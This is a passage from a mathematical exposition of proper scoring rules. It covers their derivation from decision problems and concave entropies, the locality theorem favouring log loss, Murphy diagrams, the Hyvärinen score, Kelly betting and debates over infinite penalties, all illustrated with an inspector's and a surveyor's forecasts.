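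Adding a term that depends only on the outcome to a loss never changes the best report, but multiplying the loss by such a term usually does. Suppose the firm cares more about faults and so doubles the log loss whenever the part is faulty. The best report is then proportional to the weight times the belief, which gives $1.6/(1.6+0.2)\approx0.89$ instead of 0.8. Meteorologists' *skill scores* have a similar defect. They divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest possible improvement, which depends on the outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, although the gain from misreporting becomes negligible over many forecasts.

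Propriety also assumes that the forecaster minimizes the expected loss itself. Suppose the inspector dislikes risk and minimizes the expected value of $e^{\text{loss}}$, with log loss in nats. At a belief of 0.8 he should report only 0.667, because this reduces the heavy loss he would face if the part were sound. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) applies the usual theory to the exponential of the loss to characterize the rules that make such forecasters honest. One example is the loss $\ln(1+(x-q)^2)$. Its exponential is squared error plus one, so under this rule the inspector should report his true belief, 0.8.

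### From a decision to a scoring rule

Suppose the firm chooses the best action according to the inspector's report and charges him the resulting loss. It scraps the part if he reports a fault probability above 0.6 and ships it otherwise. He pays 6 euros if the firm scraps a sound part and 4 euros if it ships a faulty one.

The same construction works for any decision problem in which every belief has a Bayes action. If $a_q$ is a Bayes action under $q$, define

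$$S(x,q)=L(x,a_q).$$

*Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) gives a short proof that this rule is proper. Someone with belief $p$ who reports $q$ expects to lose $L(p,a_q)$, because the firm takes the action $a_q$. An honest report makes the firm take $a_p$, and no action has a lower expected loss under $p$. The expected loss of an honest report is therefore $H_L(p)$, so the scoring rule has the same generalized entropy as the original decision. If several actions tie, the proof holds whichever one the firm chooses, though the choice may affect what the inspector pays for a particular part.

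The resulting rule need not be strictly proper. If the inspector believes the probability is 0.8, he expects to pay 1.20 euros whether he reports 0.61, 0.8 or 1, because the firm scraps the part in each case. He therefore gains nothing by lying or by working out whether the probability is 0.7 or 0.9.

*Proper Calibeating* (2026) also states the converse, that every proper rule comes from some decision problem. The proof is almost trivial, because the reports can serve as the actions and the score as the loss. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* (Dawid, 2006) accordingly starts from a decision problem and derives the scoring rule, the entropy and the divergence from it.

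Brehmer and Gneiting use the construction to repair improper rules. The firm finds the best report for someone who holds the stated belief, and scores that report instead. Under the linear rule, the best report is certainty in the more likely state, so the repaired rule is the zero-one loss, whose average is the misclassification rate. Under the cubed error, the firm would replace the reported odds with their square root, turning a probability of 0.8 into 0.667. The inspector then has no reason to make this change himself. Different reports still receive different scores, so the repaired rule is strictly proper.

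The repaired rule can ignore part of the forecast. For example, one criterion for comparing statistical models assigns a loss of $(x-m)^2+v$ to a forecast with mean $m$ and variance $v$ when the outcome is $x$. A surveyor scored this way should always state a variance of zero, since a larger one only adds to the loss. The repaired rule is therefore squared error, $(x-m)^2$, which doesn't depend on the stated variance.

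The linear reward on densities cannot be made into a proper scoring rule, because there is no best report to score. The surveyor can always raise the expected reward by concentrating the report more tightly around the peak of the belief.

### From a concave function to a scoring rule

We can also derive a scoring rule from its entropy. Suppose we plot the inspector's Shannon entropy in bits against the fault probability $r$. The tangent to this curve at $r=0.8$ has a height of 0.322 at $r=1$, which is the log loss of reporting 0.8 when the part is faulty. Its height at $r=0$ is 2.322, which is the log loss of the same report when the part is sound.

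Between the two ends, the tangent's height at $r$ is the expected loss of reporting 0.8 for someone whose belief is $r$. The curve is concave, so no tangent passes below it. The tangent that touches the curve at $r$ is therefore the lowest there, which means that honestly reporting $r$ gives the least expected loss.

With more than two outcomes, hyperplanes replace the tangent lines. If $H$ is a differentiable concave function of the belief and $\delta_x$ is the distribution that gives probability 1 to $x$, the rule is

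$$S(x,q)=H(q)+\nabla H(q)\cdot(\delta_x-q).$$

Here $\nabla H(q)$ is the list of partial derivatives of $H$, one for each outcome. The average of $\delta_x$ under $p$ is $p$ itself, so the expected loss is

$$S(p,q)=H(q)+\nabla H(q)\cdot(p-q)\ \ge\ H(p),$$

with equality at $q=p$. The rule is therefore proper, and its entropy is the function $H$ from which it started.

For Shannon entropy in nats, the partial derivative with respect to $q(y)$ is $-\ln q(y)-1$. Substituting this gives

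$$S(x,q)=H(q)-\ln q(x)-1+\sum_y q(y)\big[\ln q(y)+1\big]=-\ln q(x).$$

The sum equals $1-H(q)$, so everything except the log loss cancels.

For $H(q)=1-\sum_y q(y)^2$ the partial derivatives are $-2q(y)$, and

$$S(x,q)=1-\sum_y q(y)^2-2q(x)+2\sum_y q(y)^2=1-2q(x)+\sum_y q(y)^2.$$

This is the *Brier score* for any finite number of outcomes, which Grünwald and Dawid also write as $\sum_y(\delta_x(y)-q(y))^2$. For the part, it is twice the squared error. The score corrects the linear rule by keeping the reward in proportion to $q(x)$ and adding a penalty of $\sum_y q(y)^2$, which grows as the report becomes more confident. The *spherical score* instead divides the linear reward by $\sqrt{\sum_y q(y)^2}$.

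A concave function can also have corners, where it has no derivative. The inspector's scrap-or-ship entropy has one at 0.6, and every line through that point with a slope from −6 to 4 never falls below the graph. The extreme slopes correspond to scrapping and shipping, and those in between to choosing between the two at random. Any of these lines gives a proper rule.

### The characterization theorem

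The construction produces every *regular* proper rule. A rule is regular if the expected loss is finite for honest reports and never minus infinity for dishonest ones. A regular rule is proper exactly when its losses come from supporting hyperplanes of a concave function, and strictly proper exactly when that function is strictly concave, meaning that its graph contains no line segments. McCarthy stated a similar result in 1956, and Leonard Savage gave a version for finite outcome sets in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery prove the characterization for general outcome spaces.

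To show that no other proper rules are possible, let $S$ be any proper rule and define $H(p)=S(p,p)$. This is the least expected loss under $p$, so $H$ is concave. For a fixed report $q$, the expected loss $S(p,q)$ is linear in the belief $p$, never less than $H(p)$, and equal to it at $p=q$. It is therefore a supporting hyperplane of $H$ at $q$, and its value at the belief that assigns probability 1 to $x$ is the loss $S(x,q)$.

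A scoring rule can be improper even when the expected loss of an honest report is concave. Under the linear rule that loss is $2r(1-r)$, which is also the entropy of the Brier score. But the expected loss of reporting 0.8, plotted against $r$, is a line with slope −0.6, while the curve $2r(1-r)$ has slope −1.2 at $r = 0.8$. The line therefore crosses the curve, so some people can lower their expected loss by misreporting. Brehmer and Gneiting credit this example to Parry.

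The graph of Shannon entropy becomes vertical at certainty, so it has no ordinary derivative there, and Savage excluded log loss because it can be infinite. Gneiting and Raftery allow infinite losses by using a generalized tangent. Waggoner (2021) points out in *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* that their theorem still does not settle which concave functions can produce a scoring rule.

Waggoner develops linear functions that can take infinite values and uses them to show that, for finitely many outcomes, every finite concave function produces at least one proper rule if people may report any distribution. Every rule built from the function's supporting hyperplanes is proper, and it is strictly proper exactly when the function is strictly concave. The function may be discontinuous. For example, a rule can award one point for each outcome that a report gives zero probability and impose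 an infinite loss if one of those outcomes occurs. This rule is proper, but it ignores how the report divides probability among the remaining outcomes.

The result can fail when the form accepts only some distributions. Suppose the inspector may report fault probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8, and the firm chooses the semicircle $H(r)=\sqrt{(r-0.2)(0.8-r)}$ as the entropy. Its tangent at 0.2 is vertical, so a report of 0.2 would have a loss of minus infinity if the part is sound and plus infinity if it is faulty, and the expected loss would be undefined. Waggoner's general theorem adds a condition that excludes such functions. Ovcharov (2018), in *Proper scoring rules and Bregman divergence*, studies when a general function of this kind belongs to a proper rule, and whether that rule is unique.

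### Five rules and their entropies

The log and Brier scores use the reported probabilities of separate outcomes. For a quantity such as depth, a rule can instead use the reported probability $F_q(t)$ that the outcome is at most $t$. The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, takes the squared error of that probability for every threshold $t$ and adds up the results:

$$S(x,q)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F_q(t)-\mathbf 1\{x\le t\}\big)^2\,dt.$$

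The symbol $\mathbf 1\{x\le t\}$ is 1 if the outcome $x$ is at most $t$ and 0 otherwise. For each threshold $t$, an honest report of the probability that $x\le t$ gives the best expected score, so the total score over all thresholds is also proper.

| Rule | Loss when $x$ occurs | Entropy of belief $p$ | Strictly proper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | $-\log q(x)$ | $-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$ | Yes |
| Brier | $\sum_y(\delta_x(y)-q(y))^2$ | $1-\sum_x p(x)^2$ | Yes |
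| Zero-one | 0 if $x$ is the mode of $q$, otherwise 1 | $1-\max_x p(x)$ | No |
| Squared error | $(x-\text{mean of }q)^2$ | Variance of $p$ | No |
| CRPS | $\int(F_q(t)-\mathbf 1\{x\le t\})^2\,dt$ | $\int F_p(t)(1-F_p(t))\,dt$ | Yes, for beliefs with a finite mean |

For a part coded 0 or 1, the mean of a report determines the whole distribution, so squared error is strictly proper. With more possible values, two very different reports can have the same mean and therefore the same loss.

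Zero-one loss depends on even less of the report. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares formulas for combining two reports, 0.3 and 0.8. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.55, multiplying the odds gives 0.63, and taking the probability that at least one of two independent events with these probabilities occurs gives 0.86. All three are above one half, so zero-one loss gives them the same score, although the differences matter greatly for many decisions.

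The entropy of the CRPS is half the expected distance between two independent draws from the belief. For a normal belief this is $\sigma/\sqrt\pi$, so the belief of the surveyor with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres has an entropy of 5.6 centimetres. Unlike differential entropy, it is never negative, and a change of units only rescales it. If the report puts all its probability on a single value, the score is the distance between that value and the outcome.

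The CRPS also needs no density, so it can score rain forecasts, which usually give positive probability to no rain, and the belief about the gauge that may be stuck at 0. That belief has an entropy of minus infinity under log loss with length as the base measure. Under the CRPS its entropy is $1/6$, the same as for a uniform belief between 0 and 1. However, a Cauchy belief has a finite differential entropy but an infinite CRPS entropy, because its tails are too heavy.

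### A proper rule as a mixture of decisions

With only two outcomes, all proper rules are built from one kind of decision, in which the firm scraps a part when the reported fault probability is above a threshold $c$ between 0 and 1. Scrapping a sound part costs $c$, and shipping a faulty one costs $1-c$. The two actions have the same expected cost when the fault probability is $c$. The inspector's original problem has $c=0.6$, with both costs multiplied by 10.

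Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that, under mild conditions, every proper rule for two outcomes is a mixture of these problems, apart from a term that depends only on the outcome. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) loosely compares this to the way Fourier analysis builds complicated signals from simple waves. If $w(c)$ is the weight at threshold $c$, a report of $q$ has the losses

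$$S(\text{faulty},q)=\int_q^1(1-c)\,w(c)\,dc,\qquad S(\text{sound},q)=\int_0^q c\,w(c)\,dc.$$

The firm ships a part at every threshold above the report, so a faulty part incurs a cost at those thresholds and a sound part incurs one at every threshold below the report.

To find the weights for log loss, set the first integral equal to $-\ln q$ and differentiate both sides:

$$-(1-q)\,w(q)=-\frac1q,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w(q)=\frac{1}{q(1-q)}.$$

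The second integral is then $-\ln(1-q)$, as required. Measuring the loss in bits divides these weights by $\ln2$. Squared error has a constant weight of 2, and zero-one loss has all its weight at a threshold of one half. When the entropy is smooth, the weight is minus its second derivative, so the weight is greatest where the entropy curve bends most sharply.

*Learning Against Nature* (2026) describes these weights as a portfolio of future decisions. The person does not know which decision they will face, and the weight at $c$ represents how much decisions with thresholds near $c$ matter. This gives a practical reason to report a probability under a strictly proper rule even before any decision is in view.

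Log loss gives far more weight to extreme thresholds than squared error does. Its weight is about 101 at a threshold of 0.01, compared with 4 at one half. The total weight between 0.001 and 0.1 is 4.71, more than the 4.39 between 0.1 and 0.9. In the problem with threshold $c$, the expected loss of the best action is at most $c(1-c)$, which is small when $c$ is near 0 or 1. The log loss weight cancels this factor exactly, so the maximum weighted loss is the same at every threshold.

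Log loss is infinite when an event given zero probability occurs, and whether this is desirable is disputed. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who objected that log loss makes it "an unforgivable sin" to give zero probability to something extremely improbable. His objection is persuasive for an inspector whose firm will never face a decision threshold near 0 or 1, but weaker for an insurer, who could be ruined by treating a rare event as impossible.

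### When proper rules disagree

Given enough data, every strictly proper rule ranks a forecaster who reports the true probabilities above one who doesn't. Two proper rules can still rank two imperfect forecasters differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel stress that this can happen even with unlimited data.

Suppose 70% of a factory's parts are faulty. One colleague always reports 0.45 and another always reports 0.9. Their average losses over a very long run are:

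| Report | Log loss (bits) | Squared error | Scrap or ship (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.065 | 0.273 | 2.80 |
| 0.9 | 1.103 | 0.250 | 1.80 |

The report of 0.45 scores better than 0.9 under log loss, but 0.9 is better under squared error and for the firm's own decision. The two reports lead to different actions at thresholds between 0.45 and 0.9. The firm should scrap the parts if the threshold is below 0.7, as it would after hearing 0.9, and ship them if it is above 0.7, as it would after hearing 0.45. The report of 0.45 does better under log loss because log loss gives more weight to thresholds near 0.9, where the report of 0.9 leads to the wrong action.

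*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) gives a continuous example that we can apply to the buried pipe. Suppose depths vary around a known value with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Two surveyors report the right mean, one with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres and the other with 5. The wide report has a lower average log loss than the narrow one, 4.04 nats against 4.53, but a higher average CRPS, 6.6 centimetres against 6.1. Their average spherical scores for densities are exactly equal.

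Two proper scoring rules can rank real forecasts differently. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare four sources of daily solar flare forecasts. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts have a mean squared error of 0.184, better than the 0.193 of those from Trinity College Dublin. Under log loss, Trinity's forecasts average 0.587, while the Korean agency's average is infinite, because a single forecast that gives probability zero to the actual outcome makes the average infinite.

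Waghmare and Ziegel conclude that the choice of rule should depend on the application. An alternative is to plot each forecaster's average loss in the two-action problem against the threshold. Dimitriadis and colleagues call this plot a *Murphy diagram*. If one forecaster's curve is lower at every threshold, that forecaster is better under every proper rule, because the average loss under any such rule is a weighted sum of points on the curve. In the solar-flare data, the curve for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration is lower than the Korean agency's at every threshold. If the curves cross, the diagram shows which decisions each forecaster is better for.

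Proper scoring rules are guaranteed to agree on the ranking of two forecasters when both use their information correctly and one knows everything the other knows. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) notes that outside this case the ranking generally depends on the loss. For example, someone who sees both readings on the instrument also knows whether its warning light is on. Their average log loss is lower than that of someone who sees only the light, as are their average squared error (0.118 against 0.150) and average cost of scrapping or shipping (0.84 euros against 1.16).

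## What singles out the logarithm

Under every strictly proper rule, the posterior is the unique best report, so wanting honest reports is no reason to prefer log loss to the Brier score, or Shannon entropy to the other strictly concave entropies. The usual extra requirement is *locality*, which means the loss depends on the report only through the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. With three or more outcomes, log loss is essentially the only proper rule that is local. Whether a good rule must be local is much more debatable.

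### The locality theorem

The theorem has three premises:

1. When $x$ occurs, the loss of a report $q$ is $f(q(x))$, for some differentiable function $f$.
2. The rule is strictly proper.
3. There are at least three outcomes.

Suppose someone with belief $p$ starts from an honest report and moves a small probability $\varepsilon$ from outcome $y$ to outcome $x$. The expected loss changes by about

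$$\varepsilon\,\big[p(x)f'(p(x))-p(y)f'(p(y))\big].$$

If the bracket were not zero, moving a little probability from $x$ to $y$, or from $y$ to $x$, would lower the expected loss, and the honest report would not be optimal. So $p(x)f'(p(x))=p(y)f'(p(y))$.

The third outcome is what makes this equation powerful. Take any two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, and a third number $c$ so small that $a+c$ and $b+c$ are both below 1. Some belief gives $a$ and $c$ to two of the outcomes and the remainder to the others, so $af'(a)=cf'(c)$. Another belief gives $b$ and $c$ to two of the outcomes, so $bf'(b)=cf'(c)$. Hence $pf'(p)$ is the same number for every $p$. Call it $-\lambda$. Then

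$$f'(p)=-\frac{\lambda}{p},\qquad\text{so}\qquad f(p)=-\lambda\ln p+\text{constant}.$$

Strict propriety requires $\lambda$ to be positive, and its size only sets the unit. The proof still works if $f$ differs from one outcome to another, but each outcome then has its own additive constant. *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2012) states the result in this form, $a(x)-\lambda\ln q(x)$. The entropy is then Shannon's, up to scale and a term linear in the belief.

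With only two outcomes, $p(y)=1-p(x)$, so the condition becomes $pf'(p)=(1-p)f'(1-p)$. Many functions satisfy it, including squared error, $f(p)=(1-p)^2$, for which both sides equal $-2p(1-p)$. Squared error counts as local here because the probability of one outcome fixes the probability of the other.

The same formula fails with three outcomes. Suppose the inspector thinks that a part is cracked with probability 0.4, warped with probability 0.4 and sound with probability 0.2, and his loss is $(1-q(x))^2$. An honest report has an expected loss of 0.416. Reporting 0.5, 0.5 and 0 lowers it to 0.400, so he does better by reporting that the part cannot be sound. The Brier score prevents this by adding the squares of the probabilities he reported for the two outcomes that did not occur, which makes it non-local.

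In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) wanted to score students' tests so that students who state a probability for each possible answer maximize their expected score only by reporting what they believe. For questions with two answers, they gave a method for generating a practically unlimited number of such scores. For questions with more than two, they proved a negative result that later authors cite as the locality theorem. Bernardo proved a version for scientific reports in 1979, again for smooth functions.

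McCutcheon (2019), in *In favor of logarithmic scoring*, showed that the first premise need not mention differentiability. He assumes only that $f$ is strictly decreasing, with $f(1)=0$, and that the rule is strictly proper for three outcomes. If an honest report gives $a$ and $b$ to two outcomes, shifting $\varepsilon$ from the second to the first must raise the expected loss, so

$$a\,[f(a)-f(a+\varepsilon)]\;<\;b\,[f(b-\varepsilon)-f(b)].$$

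If $f$ dropped suddenly just above $a$, the left-hand side would stay above some positive number however small $\varepsilon$ was, so $f$ would also have to drop suddenly at every $b$ below $1-a$. A function with finite values cannot have sudden drops at that many points. McCutcheon uses finer comparisons of the same kind to show that $f$ has a slope everywhere between 0 and 1.

His example shows how much freedom remains when there are only two outcomes. It adds a penalty to squared error, which is 3 if the report gave the actual outcome a probability below 1/3, 1 if it gave between 1/3 and 2/3, and 0 if it gave more. If an inspector believes that one outcome has probability 0.8, his expected penalty is 0.6 if he reports more than 2/3 for that outcome, 1 if he reports between 1/3 and 2/3, and 2.4 if he reports less than 1/3. Whatever his belief, an honest report minimizes the expected penalty,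 so the total loss is strictly proper even though $f$ has two jumps.

### Does it matter where the rest of the probability went?

When outcomes have an order, locality has the odd consequence that log loss ignores how far a forecast's wrong values are from the true one. Suppose a pipe is 1 metre deep, and three surveyors each gave that depth a probability of 0.2. The first put the remaining 0.8 on 2 metres, the second put it on 5 metres, and the third spread it evenly over 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres. All three receive the same log loss, −log 0.2.

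| Where the other 0.8 went | Log loss (bits) | Brier score | CRPS (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | 2.32 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 5 metres | 2.32 | 1.28 | 2.56 |
| Evenly over 2 to 5 metres | 2.32 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

Log loss gives all three surveyors the same score. A crew that has to dig would much prefer the first surveyor's forecast to the second's, but of these rules only the CRPS scores them differently. The Brier score penalizes a surveyor for concentrating the remaining probability on one wrong depth, so it is not local, but the penalty does not depend on how far that depth is from the true one.

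Bernardo argued that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability they attach to a small interval around the true value. Gneiting and Raftery thought this debatable and pointed out that atmospheric scientists had argued for scores sensitive to distance.

McCutcheon offers two more arguments for locality, one of which concerns evidence. Someone undecided between two forecasters should multiply the odds in favour of the first by the probability the first gave to what happened, divided by the probability the second gave to it. If the more accurate forecaster must be the one the evidence favours, then the only part of a forecaster's report that can affect accuracy is the probability it gave to what happened.

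The other argument is harder to answer. Someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and, only if it lands tails, rolls a die of unknown bias. Amy gives a probability of 0.7 to heads, 0.1 to tails and a six, and 0.2 to tails without a six. Beatrice gives 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. They agree about the coin, but Amy thinks the die has a one in three chance of landing six and Beatrice thinks it has a one in two chance. The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die. The Brier score is 0.14 for Amy and 0.135 for Beatrice, so Amy does worse because of her opinion about the die.

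The philosopher Jim Joyce proposed a requirement that conflicts with this reasoning, namely that if two different reports are equally inaccurate, the report halfway between them should be more accurate than either. Log loss violates this requirement when there are three outcomes. For example, the reports (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) have the same loss when the first outcome occurs, and so does their average. McCutcheon replies that randomly changing how probability is divided among the false outcomes takes nobody further from the truth. Joyce later treated the requirement as optional.

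The surveyor who put 0.8 on 5 metres could make the same complaint as Amy. Finding the pipe at 1 metre doesn't test where he would have expected it to be if it weren't there. So a distance-sensitive score measures both how well the report fits the evidence and how serious the error is likely to be for someone who digs. That is a good reason to use one when the report is for the crew, but not when the outcomes are cracked, warped and sound, which have no natural distances between them.

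There is also a compromise between local rules and rules in which everything counts. Suppose the loss is a function of $q(x)$ plus a charge that depends on the whole report but not on the outcome. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, note that for a differentiable concave function $\phi$ the proper rules of this form are

$$S(x,q)=\phi'(q(x))+\sum_y\big[\phi(q(y))-q(y)\,\phi'(q(y))\big],$$

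with entropy $\sum_x\phi(p(x))$. For the Brier score, $\phi(s)=s-s^2$ and the charge is $\sum_y q(y)^2$. For log loss, $\phi(s)=-s\ln s$ and the charge is $\sum_y q(y)$, which is 1 for every report. Log loss is local because its charge happens to be constant.

### Scores that use the slope of a density

For a continuous quantity, a natural weaker form of locality lets the score depend on the reported density at the outcome and on its derivatives there, which depend only on the density near the outcome. Parry and colleagues call a rule local of order $m$ if it uses derivatives up to the $m$th. They find proper rules of every even order but none of odd order.

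The simplest new rule has order 2. The *Hyvärinen score* is

$$S(x,q)=\frac{q''(x)}{q(x)}-\frac12\left(\frac{q'(x)}{q(x)}\right)^2=(\ln q)''(x)+\frac12\big[(\ln q)'(x)\big]^2.$$

To see why it is proper, average the right-hand side under a belief $p$ and integrate the first term by parts. If $p\,(\ln q)'$ vanishes at both ends of the range, that term becomes $-\int p\,(\ln p)'(\ln q)'\,dx$. Completing the square gives

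$$S(p,q)=\frac12\int p\,\big[(\ln q)'-(\ln p)'\big]^2dx-\frac12\int p\,\big[(\ln p)'\big]^2dx.$$

Only the first integral depends on the report, and it is zero when $q=p$. The other term is the entropy, and its integral is the *Fisher information* of location, the average squared slope of the log density. The entropy is therefore minus half the Fisher information.

For a normal belief the Fisher information is $1/\sigma^2$, so the surveyor's instrument, which reduces the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.1 metres, lowers the Hyvärinen entropy from −12.5 to −50 per square metre. Shannon's differential entropy orders these two beliefs the same way, but the two measures differ when a belief has separate peaks. The pipe in the earlier example is equally likely to run about one metre to the left or right of a path, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres on each side. Its Hyvärinen entropy is again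 almost exactly −50, as if the surveyor knew which side the pipe was on. Its differential entropy is 0.69 nats higher than it would be if the side were known.

The score also gives the surveyor almost no incentive to report that uncertainty honestly, even though it is strictly proper. Near either location, the slope of the log density is nearly the same whether the report gives the two sides even odds or odds of 99 to 1.

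Statisticians accept this weakness because they can calculate the score without knowing the constant that makes the density integrate to 1, since multiplying a density by a constant doesn't change the slope of its logarithm. Log loss requires that constant, which is often the hardest part of the calculation for complicated models. All the rules that Parry and colleagues introduce can be calculated without it.

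One of their examples fits the pipes. Suppose depths are normal with an unknown mean $\theta$ and a known standard deviation, which we use as the unit of length. A detector finds a pipe at depth $x$ with probability $k(x)$, so the recorded depths have a density proportional to $k(x)e^{-(x-\theta)^2/2}$. The constant depends on $\theta$ through an integral that usually has no closed form. Minimizing the average Hyvärinen score over $n$ recorded depths avoids the integral and gives

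$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[x_i-(\ln k)'(x_i)\big].$$

If $k(x)=1/(1+e^{x-c})$, the detector has an even chance of finding a pipe at depth $c$. In this case, the correction adds to each recorded depth the probability that the detector would have missed a pipe there, then averages the results.

Dawid and colleagues do the same for discrete outcomes, where a rule may use the probabilities of neighbouring outcomes instead of derivatives. They apply it to estimating the number of fish in a lake by repeatedly catching one, tagging it and putting it back. The number of fish never caught is unknown, and the usual way to allow for this requires solving an equation numerically. A local rule that leaves out the zero count gives an explicit formula. If 100 catches yield 80 different fish, 64 of which are caught only once, the estimated average number of catches per fish is $(100-64)/80=0.45$,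 which implies about 222 fish in the lake.

### Forecasts made in stages

People who doubt locality may still want losses to add across successive questions. Suppose the firm first asks the inspector for the probability that the part is sound and then, if it isn't, for the probability of each fault. However the firm divides the question, it wants his total loss to be the same as if he had given all three probabilities at once. It also wants the loss to be zero when he gives probability 1 to something that happens.

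These requirements imply locality. Suppose the first stage of the forecast covers only whether $x$ occurs. If $x$ occurs, no uncertainty remains, so the second stage adds no loss. The total loss is then the loss of a two-outcome forecast with probabilities $q(x)$ and $1-q(x)$, so it can depend only on $q(x)$. If the loss is also proper and there are at least three outcomes, the locality theorem implies that the loss must be log loss.

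McCutcheon gives an example in which the ranking of two forecasters by squared error depends on whether two events are scored separately or jointly. One forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/2 in both New York and Tokyo, and the other gives it 1/3 in New York and 4/5 in Tokyo. Both consider the two events independent, and it rains in both cities. Adding the squared errors for the two cities gives the second forecaster the lower loss, 0.484 against 0.500. Applying the Brier score to the four combinations of weather gives the first the lower loss, 0.750 against 0.844. Log loss is 2 bits for the first and 1.907 bits for the second by either method.

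A knockout tournament with 64 players has 63 contests and $2^{63}$ possible sets of results. To compute the log loss for the whole tournament, a forecaster only has to forecast each contest once its players are known and add the losses. The Brier score for the whole tournament also requires probabilities for contests that never took place.

Ruling out a false outcome also never raises the log loss, since conditioning on that information cannot lower the probability of the true outcome. It can, however, raise the Brier score. Suppose the inspector gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 to cracked, warped and sound, and the part is in fact cracked. He then learns, correctly, that it is not sound, and conditioning raises the probability of a crack to 0.18. His log loss falls from 3.32 to 2.46 bits, but his Brier score rises from 1.215 to 1.339 because the probability of a warp has also gone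 up, to 0.82. This is consistent with the Brier score being proper, since propriety guarantees an improvement only on average, and the inspector did expect the information to help. Still, it is strange for a measure of accuracy to penalize him for correctly ruling out a false outcome.

### Codes and bets

In two well-known problems, the logarithm follows from the problem itself. One is coding, where the loss is the number of digits in the codeword, $w(x)$, which involves no logarithm. But a reader can tell where each codeword ends only if the lengths satisfy $\sum_x 2^{-w(x)}\le1$, which limits how many codewords can be short. This is why the clerk's codewords corresponded to a report, $q(x)=2^{-w(x)}$, whose log loss in bits is the length.

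The other problem is gambling. John Kelly, a colleague of Shannon's at Bell Labs, published the connection in 1956. Suppose the inspector may bet on each part in a long run that all tested "faulty", and a bookmaker pays double the stake on either state. Each part is faulty with probability 0.8. The inspector puts a fraction $b$ of his money on "faulty" and the rest on "sound", and does the same again with whatever he has after each bet. His money is multiplied by $2b$ when the part is faulty and by $2(1-b)$ when it is sound. After $n$ parts, of which $k$ were faulty, the total factor is

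$$(2b)^k\,\big(2(1-b)\big)^{n-k}.$$

In a long run, $k/n$ approaches 0.8. The logarithm of the factor, divided by the number of bets, therefore approaches

$$0.8\log_2(2b)+0.2\log_2\big(2(1-b)\big)=1-\big[-0.8\log_2 b-0.2\log_2(1-b)\big].$$

The bracket is the expected log loss of reporting $b$. The fastest growth comes from $b=0.8$, where the rate is $1-0.722=0.278$ bits per bet.

| Fraction on "faulty" | Growth rate (bits per bet) | Long-run factor per bet | Average factor per bet |
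|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.278 | 1.21 | 1.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.214 | 1.16 | 1.48 |
| 0.99 | −0.340 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
| 1 | minus infinity | 0 | 1.60 |

At a fraction of 0.99 the inspector almost certainly goes broke in the long run, even though every bet is in his favour. He should still divide his money according to his belief when the odds are not even, provided the bookmaker takes no cut. If the bookmaker pays $o(x)$ times the stake, the odds add $\log o(x)$ to the log of his money, and this term depends only on the outcome. If the bookmaker does take a cut, it may be better to keep some money back.

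The last column shows how much the argument depends on reinvestment. Someone who only wants the highest average wealth should bet everything on "faulty" every time. After 100 bets, that person has $2^{100}$ times the original stake with a probability of about one in five billion, and otherwise nothing. Few people would want this gamble, but wanting it involves no mathematical error. A gambler who can stake only a fixed sum each time also has no reason to use the logarithm, since gains then add instead of multiplying.

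### Infinite penalties and rare events

Under any local proper rule for three or more outcomes, the loss grows without limit as the probability assigned to the true outcome approaches zero. So a firm that wants to limit the penalty for every possible report has to give up locality or propriety. Shuford and colleagues thought this made the logarithmic system impossible to use as it stood, because a teacher can't give a student a score of minus infinity.

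The complaint also has a theoretical version. According to Bernardo's *Bayesian Statistics*, the usual axioms of rational choice imply that a utility function should be bounded. Log loss is unbounded, so it cannot exactly represent the preferences of someone who satisfies those axioms.

McCutcheon answers that the problem is small in practice. Even if an event with a reported probability of one in a trillion happens, the loss is only about 40 bits. He thinks the infinite penalty for a report of zero is fair, since someone who gives a real possibility zero probability would accept any number of losing bets against it. A firm can also forbid reports below 0.001, which limits the loss to about 10 bits. Forecasters whose probabilities are all at least 0.001 still minimize their expected loss by reporting them honestly.

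Selten, who called the infinite penalty unforgiving, also worried about small nonzero probabilities. In *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998), he sought a way to compare theories by their success in experiments. He pointed out that a theory seldom gives good grounds for choosing a probability of $10^{-10}$ over $10^{-5}$, yet under log loss that choice could decide the comparison.

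McCutcheon replies with the example of a coin that has a probability of $10^{-5}$ of landing on its edge. A forecaster who gives this event a probability of $10^{-10}$ raises the expected loss by less than 0.0002 bits per toss. The reply holds for expected loss, but an experimenter has a finite sample. If the coin lands on its edge once, that forecaster loses an extra 16.6 bits, enough to cancel an advantage of 0.01 bits per toss built up over about 1,660 tosses. Selten's worry is therefore reasonable when samples are small or when a clerical error can produce an "impossible" result.

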